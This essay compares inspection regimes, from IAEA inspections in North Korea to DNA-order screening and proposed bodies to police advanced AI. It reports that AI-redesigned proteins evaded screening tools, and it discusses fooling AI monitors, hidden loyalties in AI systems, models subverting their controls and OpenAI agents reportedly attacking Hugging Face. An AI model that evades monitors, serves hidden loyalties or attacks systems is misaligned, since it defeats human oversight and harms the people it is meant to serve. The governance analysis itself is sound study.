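North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix explained why his inspectors doubted the declaration. Their samples of nuclear waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and their samples of the declared plutonium pointed to waste they had not seen. The inspectors could not tell from their analysis whether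 the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The waste was a better clue than the plutonium itself, because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two likely waste stores. At one, inspectors had seen what they were told was a one-storey building, but earlier pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Somebody had covered the other site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

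Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would accept that more easily. When it did not agree, he sent the formal demand on 9 February. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. On 25 February the agency's governing board saw the satellite pictures and called for access. North Korea refused, citing a military exercise in South Korea, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. Blix offered arrangements to protect military secrets, much as managed access does, but North Korea would not discuss a special inspection.

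The board declared North Korea in breach of its agreement on 1 April, 51 days after the demand, and reported the breach to the Security Council. On 11 May, the Council called on North Korea to comply, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. By then, 91 days after the demand, nobody had taken a sample at either site.

In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. It still kept the inspectors from the two sites. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), it said that its inspection agreement was "as good as suspended" and that the visits it still allowed were voluntary goodwill. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), the agency removed its inspectors by March 1994. In May North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel without them, although the agency had said its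 inspectors needed to be there to learn how much plutonium the reactor had made. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Whether the inspectors or the governments were the weak point

The main weakness in 1993 was that member states lacked the will to enforce the rules. The inspectors had detected North Korea's false declaration within a year, using laboratory analysis and other countries' satellite images, and they had a legal right to ask for more access. They could not force their way into an armed state, but only an army could have done that. Blix told the Security Council that his agency needed its backing when a state resisted. The Council had the authority to impose sanctions but instead asked North Korea to comply.

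Governments were understandably cautious, since a war over whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms could have killed very large numbers of people in Korea. Baruch's Authority would have had a simpler case. North Korea's plant for separating plutonium would have been illegal as soon as the state ran it, so nobody would have needed to match waste samples. But some government would still have had to be willing to send soldiers, and abolishing the veto would not have ensured that.

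The limits on the chemical inspectors may matter more than this comparison suggests. The delay of up to five days lowers the chance of finding proof, which makes governments less willing to request an inspection. The OPCW's Director-General also cannot start a challenge inspection, so a government always has to make the accusation and risk retaliation. Member states could amend the treaty to let the Director-General start one on the same terms, with 12 hours for the Council to stop it. Inspectors would then be more likely to reach a suspicious site, though a state could still refuse them entry, as North Korea did. But many member states may prefer a system in which only a government can request an inspection.

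## Screening DNA orders instead of watching people

A government under suspicion can keep weapons inspectors outside a site for days while it removes the evidence. A company that sells something a plotter needs has more control than those inspectors, because it can check his order and refuse to ship it. This suggests a narrow alternative to the freedom tags that Bostrom imagined. A society could monitor the few steps that a dangerous project can't avoid, instead of watching everyone. DNA manufacturing is the best-developed example.

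Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. A researcher sends a company a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and within days the company mails back a vial of the molecule. Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, a few of which are potent toxins. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, points out that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. The DNA manufacturer is therefore well placed to stop a dangerous design from being made.

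### From order to vial

A careful company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible reason to want the DNA. It then uses software to compare the ordered sequence, and the protein it encodes, with a list of "sequences of concern" from dangerous microbes and toxins.

Compiling that list takes judgment. Governments regulate named organisms and toxins, but according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, their lists do not specify which sequences matter. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has curated a shared database to fill this gap. Listing too many sequences is also a problem, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives.

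When the software flags an order, someone at the company examines it. If the match is innocent, the order goes ahead. Otherwise the company can question the customer, ask for a licence or consult the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. It may then ship the DNA, refuse, or report the order to the authorities.

Delay helps the guardian here. Plotters in the warehouse can keep working while a judge considers a warrant, but a plotter waiting for DNA cannot use it until the company ships it, so the company can spend a week checking a doubtful order. Honest customers have to wait too, and Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig warned in heise online's *Study* that lengthy authorization could hinder legitimate work, such as developing vaccines based on viral sequences.

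False alarms also do less harm than they would under universal surveillance. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, though he can count only the attempts that somebody noticed. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, one of them is malicious, and the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. About 1,000 innocent customers would come under suspicion for every plotter, the same ratio as in an earlier example of universal surveillance. But most of these customers would just have to answer an email, rather than face the risk of prison as they might under universal surveillance.

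### Checking an order without reading it

Screening involves two secrets: the customer's sequence, which may be a valuable invention, and the hazard list, which may be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a project that offers free screening software, argues that a public list cannot include a newly discovered threat without giving potential attackers a blueprint. Its system uses cryptography to compare an order with the list without revealing either to the party holding the other.

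The provider's computer divides the order into short overlapping stretches and turns each into a number. It disguises each number with a random secret and sends it to several servers that each hold one share of a secret key. The servers apply their shares and send back the results. The provider's computer combines these and removes the disguise, which leaves a code for that stretch of DNA. It then sends the code to a database of codes made from the hazard list with the same key, and the database reports any match.

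A toy version shows why this works. After every calculation, keep only the remainder from dividing by 23:

1. The stretch of DNA has the number 4. The provider picks 3 as its secret and sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
2. Two servers hold the key shares 2 and 3. One returns 18², which leaves 2, and the other returns 18³, which leaves 13.
3. The provider multiplies the answers, and 2 × 13 = 26 leaves 3.
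4. To undo its secret, it raises this to the fourth power, and 3⁴ = 81 leaves 12.

The full key is 2 + 3 = 5, and 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves 12. The provider gets the right code without learning the key, and the servers never receive the number 4. Real systems use far longer numbers, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

The system's developers claim on a page published by the MIT Media Lab that hacking even several servers "would uncover nothing". This is true only if the hackers get too few shares to rebuild the key. In the toy version, someone with both shares could compute the code for any sequence and test guesses against the list. The operators must also limit how many sequences each user can submit, or a user could discover parts of the list by trial and error.

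Within those limits, privacy makes the screening more effective. Companies have less reason to avoid an outside service that cannot read their customers' designs, and experts can add threats that they would not want to publish. SecureDNA says the cost of screening has deterred some providers, and automatic checking lowers it. The privacy is incomplete, because the company still needs the customer's name and a person has to look at a flagged order. But orders that match no listed threat stay private from the screening service, whereas freedom tags would record everyone and rely on officials not to look at the recordings.

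A hidden list makes accountability harder because outsiders cannot check that it contains only hazards. A dishonest operator could add sequences from a rival company's vaccine. But the customer would know the order had been refused and could complain, whereas most people under secret surveillance never learn of it. A list of DNA sequences is also hard to use against journalists or strikers.

### Testing the software with AI-designed proteins

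In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a test of this software in the journal *Science*. They wanted to know whether artificial intelligence could redesign a harmful protein so that it no longer resembled anything on the list but might still work. They generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools.

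The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged about 23 per cent of the variants. After most suppliers repaired their software, the average detection rate rose to 72 per cent. Science News reports that the repaired tools missed about 3 per cent. The two figures probably describe different groups of variants. The 3 per cent seems to apply to those that a computer model rated most likely to keep their function, which were the researchers' main concern.

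Nobody made the proteins, so the test does not show how many would have been harmful. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave the four repaired tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they have an interest in finding that screening works. But the researchers also expect the protection to weaken as design tools improve, and report that software that judges a sequence by what it does instead of what it resembles is not ready for use.

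The researchers kept the flaw secret while suppliers fixed it, as computer security specialists do with a newly found weakness. Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the major screening tools had a first fix within a week or two. The team then spent months extending the work to more proteins, told the industry consortium in about July 2024, and released a first public version that December. Deciding what to publish took much longer than the fix. Some advisers wanted full openness so that others could check the work, but some feared the details would help an attacker.

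Their compromise was to publish the main findings and let IBBIS control access to the rest. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose to a committee of biosecurity experts, and sign an agreement before receiving anything. The altered sequences, the record of which ones the tools caught, and the code are in separate tiers. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. The rules allow it to release material once the danger has passed. This is a small working example of structured transparency, which reveals information only to those who need it for a stated purpose.

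The arrangement gives outsiders a better chance to check the claims than they had with Section 702, because qualified researchers can apply to see the evidence and repeat the test. But it began only because Horvitz was curious and two DNA companies agreed to help. Diggans would like a similar study every six months. A government could require such studies and make suppliers fix the problems found.

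### Companies and machines outside the system

Screening does little good if a plotter can easily buy DNA from a provider that doesn't screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide map of more than 700 providers, only 69 of which have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives an older estimate that the consortium's members make up roughly 80 per cent of the industry. Both figures could be right if the large companies screen and many small ones do not.

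If a plotter chose a supplier at random in proportion to its size, 80 per cent coverage and 97 per cent detection would stop about 78 per cent of attempts. Perfect software would raise this only to 80 per cent. If he looked for a supplier that did not screen, even perfect software at the others would not stop him. Extending basic checks to more companies is therefore worth more than perfecting the checks at the best companies. Zakaria and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and warn that very demanding standards may put small providers off screening.

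Even consortium members can perform badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, who placed orders in the name of a fictitious organization with no laboratory. Thirty-six of 38 providers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, shipped it DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. Harder questions about the customer might have stopped many of these orders. But a company that asks them spends money and may lose the sale to a competitor, while the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes to everyone.

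Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, create another gap because no company sees each order. American policy encourages their makers to screen customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Screening the buyer does not help if the buyer later sells the machine or lets someone else use it. The machine could instead check each sequence automatically before making it, but the maker would have to prevent users from disabling the check.

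### The law in 2026

By June 2026 neither the United States, the European Union nor the United Kingdom had a law in force that required every DNA provider to screen its orders:

| | Position in June 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Funding rules and an executive order; bills before Congress | The order asks agencies for a strategy that reaches beyond federally funded research |
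| **European Union** | A proposed law, the European Biotech Act of December 2025 | Compulsory screening, reports of suspicious transactions, checks built into benchtop machines |
| **United Kingdom** | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Customers, sequences, flagged orders and benchtop machines |

The American funding rules date from 2024 and were meant to direct federal research money to companies that screen. Diggans said in October 2025 that the government was rewriting them. These rules cannot bind a plotter, who does not need a grant, but they can lead companies that want university business to screen every customer. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would make screening of sequences and customers compulsory. Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology* still described it as a proposal.

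Zakaria and colleagues class the European Union as an "adopter" of screening and Britain as a "partial adopter". This is generous to the Union, which has only a proposal that binds nobody, while companies in Britain can already follow British guidance. An international technical standard published in 2024 sets out how to screen, but each country decides whether to require it.

### How much a chokepoint can do

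The case for guarding chokepoints is that it removes some risk while giving the guardian very little power over citizens. A DNA company can refuse a sale, but it cannot search a house or detain anyone. In Mann's terms, screening adds infrastructural power and almost no despotic power. If screening is abused, the victims are mostly scientists whose experiments are delayed, and they know they have been refused.

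Bostrom accepts that such measures help, but says they give "partial protection against a limited set" of black balls. Suppose half of all future plots to cause mass death need made-to-order DNA, and screening stops 80 per cent of those. Screening would then cut the total risk by 40 per cent, but plots of every other kind would be as dangerous as before. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in 1993 without ordering any DNA. Its sarin did depend on chemicals that an affiliate had to buy, so screening chemical orders might have exposed it. The easy bomb is made from household materials, so screening purchases would not catch it.

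Universal surveillance is meant to cover these cases, but it has part of the same weakness. The software behind a freedom tag can flag someone assembling a weapon only if its designers have some idea what the weapon looks like. Surveillance has an advantage once a first attack has revealed the method, because officials can then look for it everywhere, but this is too late if that attack devastates civilization.

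Screening may also work only temporarily. Better design tools could make dangerous sequences harder to recognize, and people might learn to build DNA synthesis machines from ordinary parts. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. This could keep screening effective for longer, but would give those companies and their monitors considerable control over biological research.

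Temporary protection can still be worth having. If the risk of catastrophe is, hypothetically, 1 per cent a year, it reaches about 18 per cent over 20 years. Cutting the annual risk by 40 per cent lowers the 20-year risk to about 11 per cent and gives governments time to install air-cleaning equipment and stockpile masks. Repeating the 2025 test regularly would show legislators whether screening was becoming less effective before they had to decide on anything more intrusive.

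## Proposed bodies to police advanced AI

A DNA company can refuse an order before anyone has a dangerous vial. Some researchers who fear advanced AI think the specialized chips that companies use to train large models offer a similar chokepoint. But AI complicates the guardian's task because it could be both the danger and the guardian's best tool. Software that can read a whole country's messages might find the four people in the warehouse, and it could also find everyone organizing against the government.

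### What inspectors could see, stop and take

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, think that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, urged governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if they decide to. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had contained a draft moratorium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a much more detailed treaty, to be led by the United States and China.

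Their draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily.

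Every owner of a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to place it in a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller owners could do little harm unobserved. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun parts of the work. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

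The treaty would not transfer ownership of chips, but someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take chips under its constitutional power to seize private property, if it paid compensation.

The draft also restricts research, which is much more intrusive than inspecting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips could do in a week. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, perhaps including those in people's homes. To avoid this, the draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and have officials interview scientists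 and protect whistleblowers. Thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Questioning scientists about their ideas would give officials a power over people that they don't get from inspecting chips, which is more like screening DNA orders.

### Who could overrule the inspectors

A technical body under a Director-General would run the system. An Executive Council would sit above it, at first with only two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council could adopt new measures only if both agreed. Other states might join later. Until then they could take part in the Council's debates by invitation but could not vote.

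In an urgent case, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This resembles Ackerman's proposal to let an executive act for a week without legislative approval, except that two governments take the place of the legislature. The article that grants this power does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change after it lapses.

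Baruch wanted to take the veto away from great powers, while Scher and colleagues give it to the two whose cooperation they need most. This is the cautious choice for training runs, because either government can block one, but it is less cautious for inspections. The Council must approve challenge inspections, and it generally decides by consensus, so either government could block inspections of its own sites unless the detailed procedure makes an exception. Each would then have to rely on its own spies, which the draft expects them to use anyway.

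The two governments would watch each other for cheating, but neither has much reason to protect the other's citizens. If Chinese officials used the list of AI researchers to harass critics, American inspectors might not object as long as nobody trained a forbidden model. The researchers would be in the position of group A in Weingast's game.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, international controls and more openness as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a serious argument if such a system is close. But in a table published six months earlier, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as "Mid" both under a halt and under light regulation like today's. They favor a halt mainly because of the danger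 of losing control of AI, which they rated "Low" under a halt and "High" under light regulation.

### Objections to a halt

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published before the draft treaty, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that a moratorium would hold, because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expected rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. The draft's inspections would help with the suspicion of secret work, since large data centres are hard to hide, but they give rivals no reason to give up capabilities that both want. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

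A state could also break the treaty openly. If 16 chips need two years to reach the upper limit, 100,000 chips running equally efficiently would need less than three hours. They could complete a run 100 times larger in under 12 days. By comparison, governments took 91 days just to ask North Korea to comply with an inspection demand in 1993. The limit is deliberately low, so passing it would not necessarily be dangerous, but other states might have very little time to agree on sanctions or force. Destroying the chips would give those states years to respond, but people would lose everything else they use the chips for.

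Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that people learn to make AI safe by working with the most capable models, so a pause could slow safety research too. She added that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers might make a sudden leap when it ended. The draft lets the Council limit chip production, which would make the leap smaller. It also lets researchers study existing models, but it is disputed whether those resemble a future superintelligence closely enough for this research to help.

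### A monitor that erases what it reads

Inspectors who read a company's training code could steal it. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues offered a general approach to such problems in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). An inspector often needs only the answer to one question, not the data behind it. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport can signal that a suitcase may contain explosives without revealing the owner's clothes or letters.

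An AI system could answer more complicated questions. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed that a capable model could act as a trusted go-between for two parties who will not show each other their data. The model would work under strict limits on its inputs and outputs, and would keep nothing afterwards.

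Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ operations, and American inspectors must check that it uses only approved methods:

1. The two governments agree on the monitor's software and rules, and record a digital fingerprint of both.
2. The company loads its code into a sealed computer. A chip inside signs a statement that the computer is running software with the agreed fingerprint.
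3. The monitor compares the code with the list of approved methods.
4. It gives one of four answers: "approved", "banned method", "unclear" or "file incomplete".
5. The computer erases the code and the monitor's working notes. It keeps the answer and a fingerprint of the code.
6. The inspectors approve the run, refuse it or ask for a human examination.

Choosing among four answers conveys only two bits of information, so one answer cannot reveal the company's design. But two bits would be enough to spy on the company if the American government secretly changed the monitor's rules so that "unclear" meant "this company works for the Chinese navy".

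Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, some of which engineers can already build:

| What the system must do | Tools that exist | What still requires trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the code from inspectors | Processors that keep data encrypted in memory | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with it |
| Limit what the answer reveals | A short list of permitted answers | Whoever decides what each answer means |
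| Show that the code is genuine | Rerunning random parts of the training | That the company has no hidden chips |
| Show that the agreed monitor ran | Signed software fingerprints | That the monitor judges correctly |
| Control changes to the rules | Locks that need two keys | That the two keyholders do not collude |

Secure computation already works for some narrower tasks. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the computation took just over a minute in one confidential biosecurity test. Google DeepMind staff also described an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Judging unfamiliar code is much harder, especially if someone has written it to fool the monitor. Researchers have extracted secrets from supposedly sealed processors that they could physically handle, and the company being inspected could have the same access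 because it would own the building where the processors are kept.

Inspectors who rerun parts of a training run are more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. If they rerun a random 5 per cent of the segments, their chance of finding at least one disguised segment is about 40 per cent if the company has disguised ten, and about 92 per cent if it has disguised 50.

Erasing the data keeps a later government from searching old records, but that government could still change what the monitor reports in the future. Similar monitors on everyone's telephone would therefore still risk turnkey totalitarianism. Erasure also makes mistakes harder to prove. The fingerprint in step 5 partly solves this, because the company can keep its own copy of the code, show that it matches the fingerprint, and demand a second test.

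### When rulers no longer need cooperation

A ruler who wants to misuse a security institution has always needed many people to carry out orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need. Soldiers may refuse to fire, clerks may withhold files and engineers may talk to journalists, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could also hide a loyalty to one person inside a system that seems to serve everyone. Even without obedient replacements or hidden loyalties, a small group with sole access to the best AI could plan and hack far better than its opponents.

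Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order then has a 13 per cent chance of being carried out. If obedient software replaces 90 of the people, that chance rises to 82 per cent. These figures only illustrate how automation can remove chances for refusal, because real people do not decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and fear can keep everyone quiet. Many rulers have also found enough willing helpers without AI.

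Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. A system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better check than the officers in the nuclear chain of command, who have minutes to judge an order and could lose their careers for refusing it. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal, so changing it would need at least as strong a check as using it, perhaps with a court holding one of the keys.

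A halt on new training would not remove this danger, because governments could keep running the models they already have. A ruler would also know exactly where his rivals' computers were, because the data centres would be monitored.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, connects both dangers to the narrow corridor. AI could make a state so good at watching and controlling people that society could no longer restrain it. Alternatively, companies and private groups could adopt AI faster than public agencies, until the state could not enforce its laws and lost its legitimacy. Guarding against the first danger could worsen the second, because keeping powerful AI from the police to protect liberty might leave them helpless against someone who has it. The paper recommends keeping people in charge of important official decisions. It describes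 how a country could leave the corridor but does not measure how close any country is to doing so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These pledges are a small test of whether a powerful organization will accept inspectors when no law requires it to.

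Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced terms for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what was redacted.

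Other evaluators at Anthropic have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first named evaluator, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

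On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. It is the largest of these projects for which a team size and length are public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine one large training run, less than it had proposed, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand their models.

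NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

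Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because it at least shows readers where evidence is missing. The judges in the Carter Page case had no such warning about what the FBI had left out.

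Evaluators also need employees to speak to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

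Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. Even an evaluator with full access may therefore report honestly that a model behaved well and still be wrong about what it will do in use.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

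President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, make an internal team responsible for checking the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

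Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its announced job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, so the report would be due about 1 February 2027. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

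Choosing Clayton could be useful, since intelligence agencies know about foreign projects and hacking. But Trump also told the force to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." An official with that aim may hesitate to recommend a delay. His agencies would also be likely customers for AI surveillance, and much of their use of it would be secret.

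Some members of the force have stronger powers in their other jobs. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as a member. The commission has opened an investigation of AI companies and can legally demand documents from them. States can act too. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), California and Delaware had earlier obtained 20 concessions when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, including a requirement that directors consider only its public mission in safety decisions.

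| Body | What it can compel | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Only the access in its agreement; it can publish without approval | Anthropic, through redactions that METR can dispute |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only the access in their agreements | OpenAI, which controls much of the access |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Each company's board committee and chosen auditor |
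| Super Intelligence Force | No power to enter a company or stop training in its announced mandate | The president and his chief of staff; Congress through hearings and budgets |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Courts and Congress |
| Draft treaty's technical body | A halt to training; chips switched off | The American and Chinese governments |

The evaluators can expose a problem but cannot stop it. The treaty body could stop training, but the people it governs would have little say. A national law could combine some enforcement power with accountability by giving inspectors a right of entry and the power to order a short halt, and by making them answer to a judge.

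Delays in tracing an attack would limit even that arrangement. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's August incident report and Fortune's coverage. Unless an inspector had noticed something that OpenAI had not, even one who needed no permission would have acted a week after the attack ended.

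Automatic monitors might shorten the delay, but they would raise false alarms, so someone would have to decide whether to pause the chips without yet knowing what had happened. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. If failing to pause during a real attack would cause $500 million in harm, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 per cent. An inspector could order the pause at once and justify it to a judge the next day, as the Attorney General does with an emergency wiretap. Under the evaluators' agreements and the accord, only the company can order a pause.
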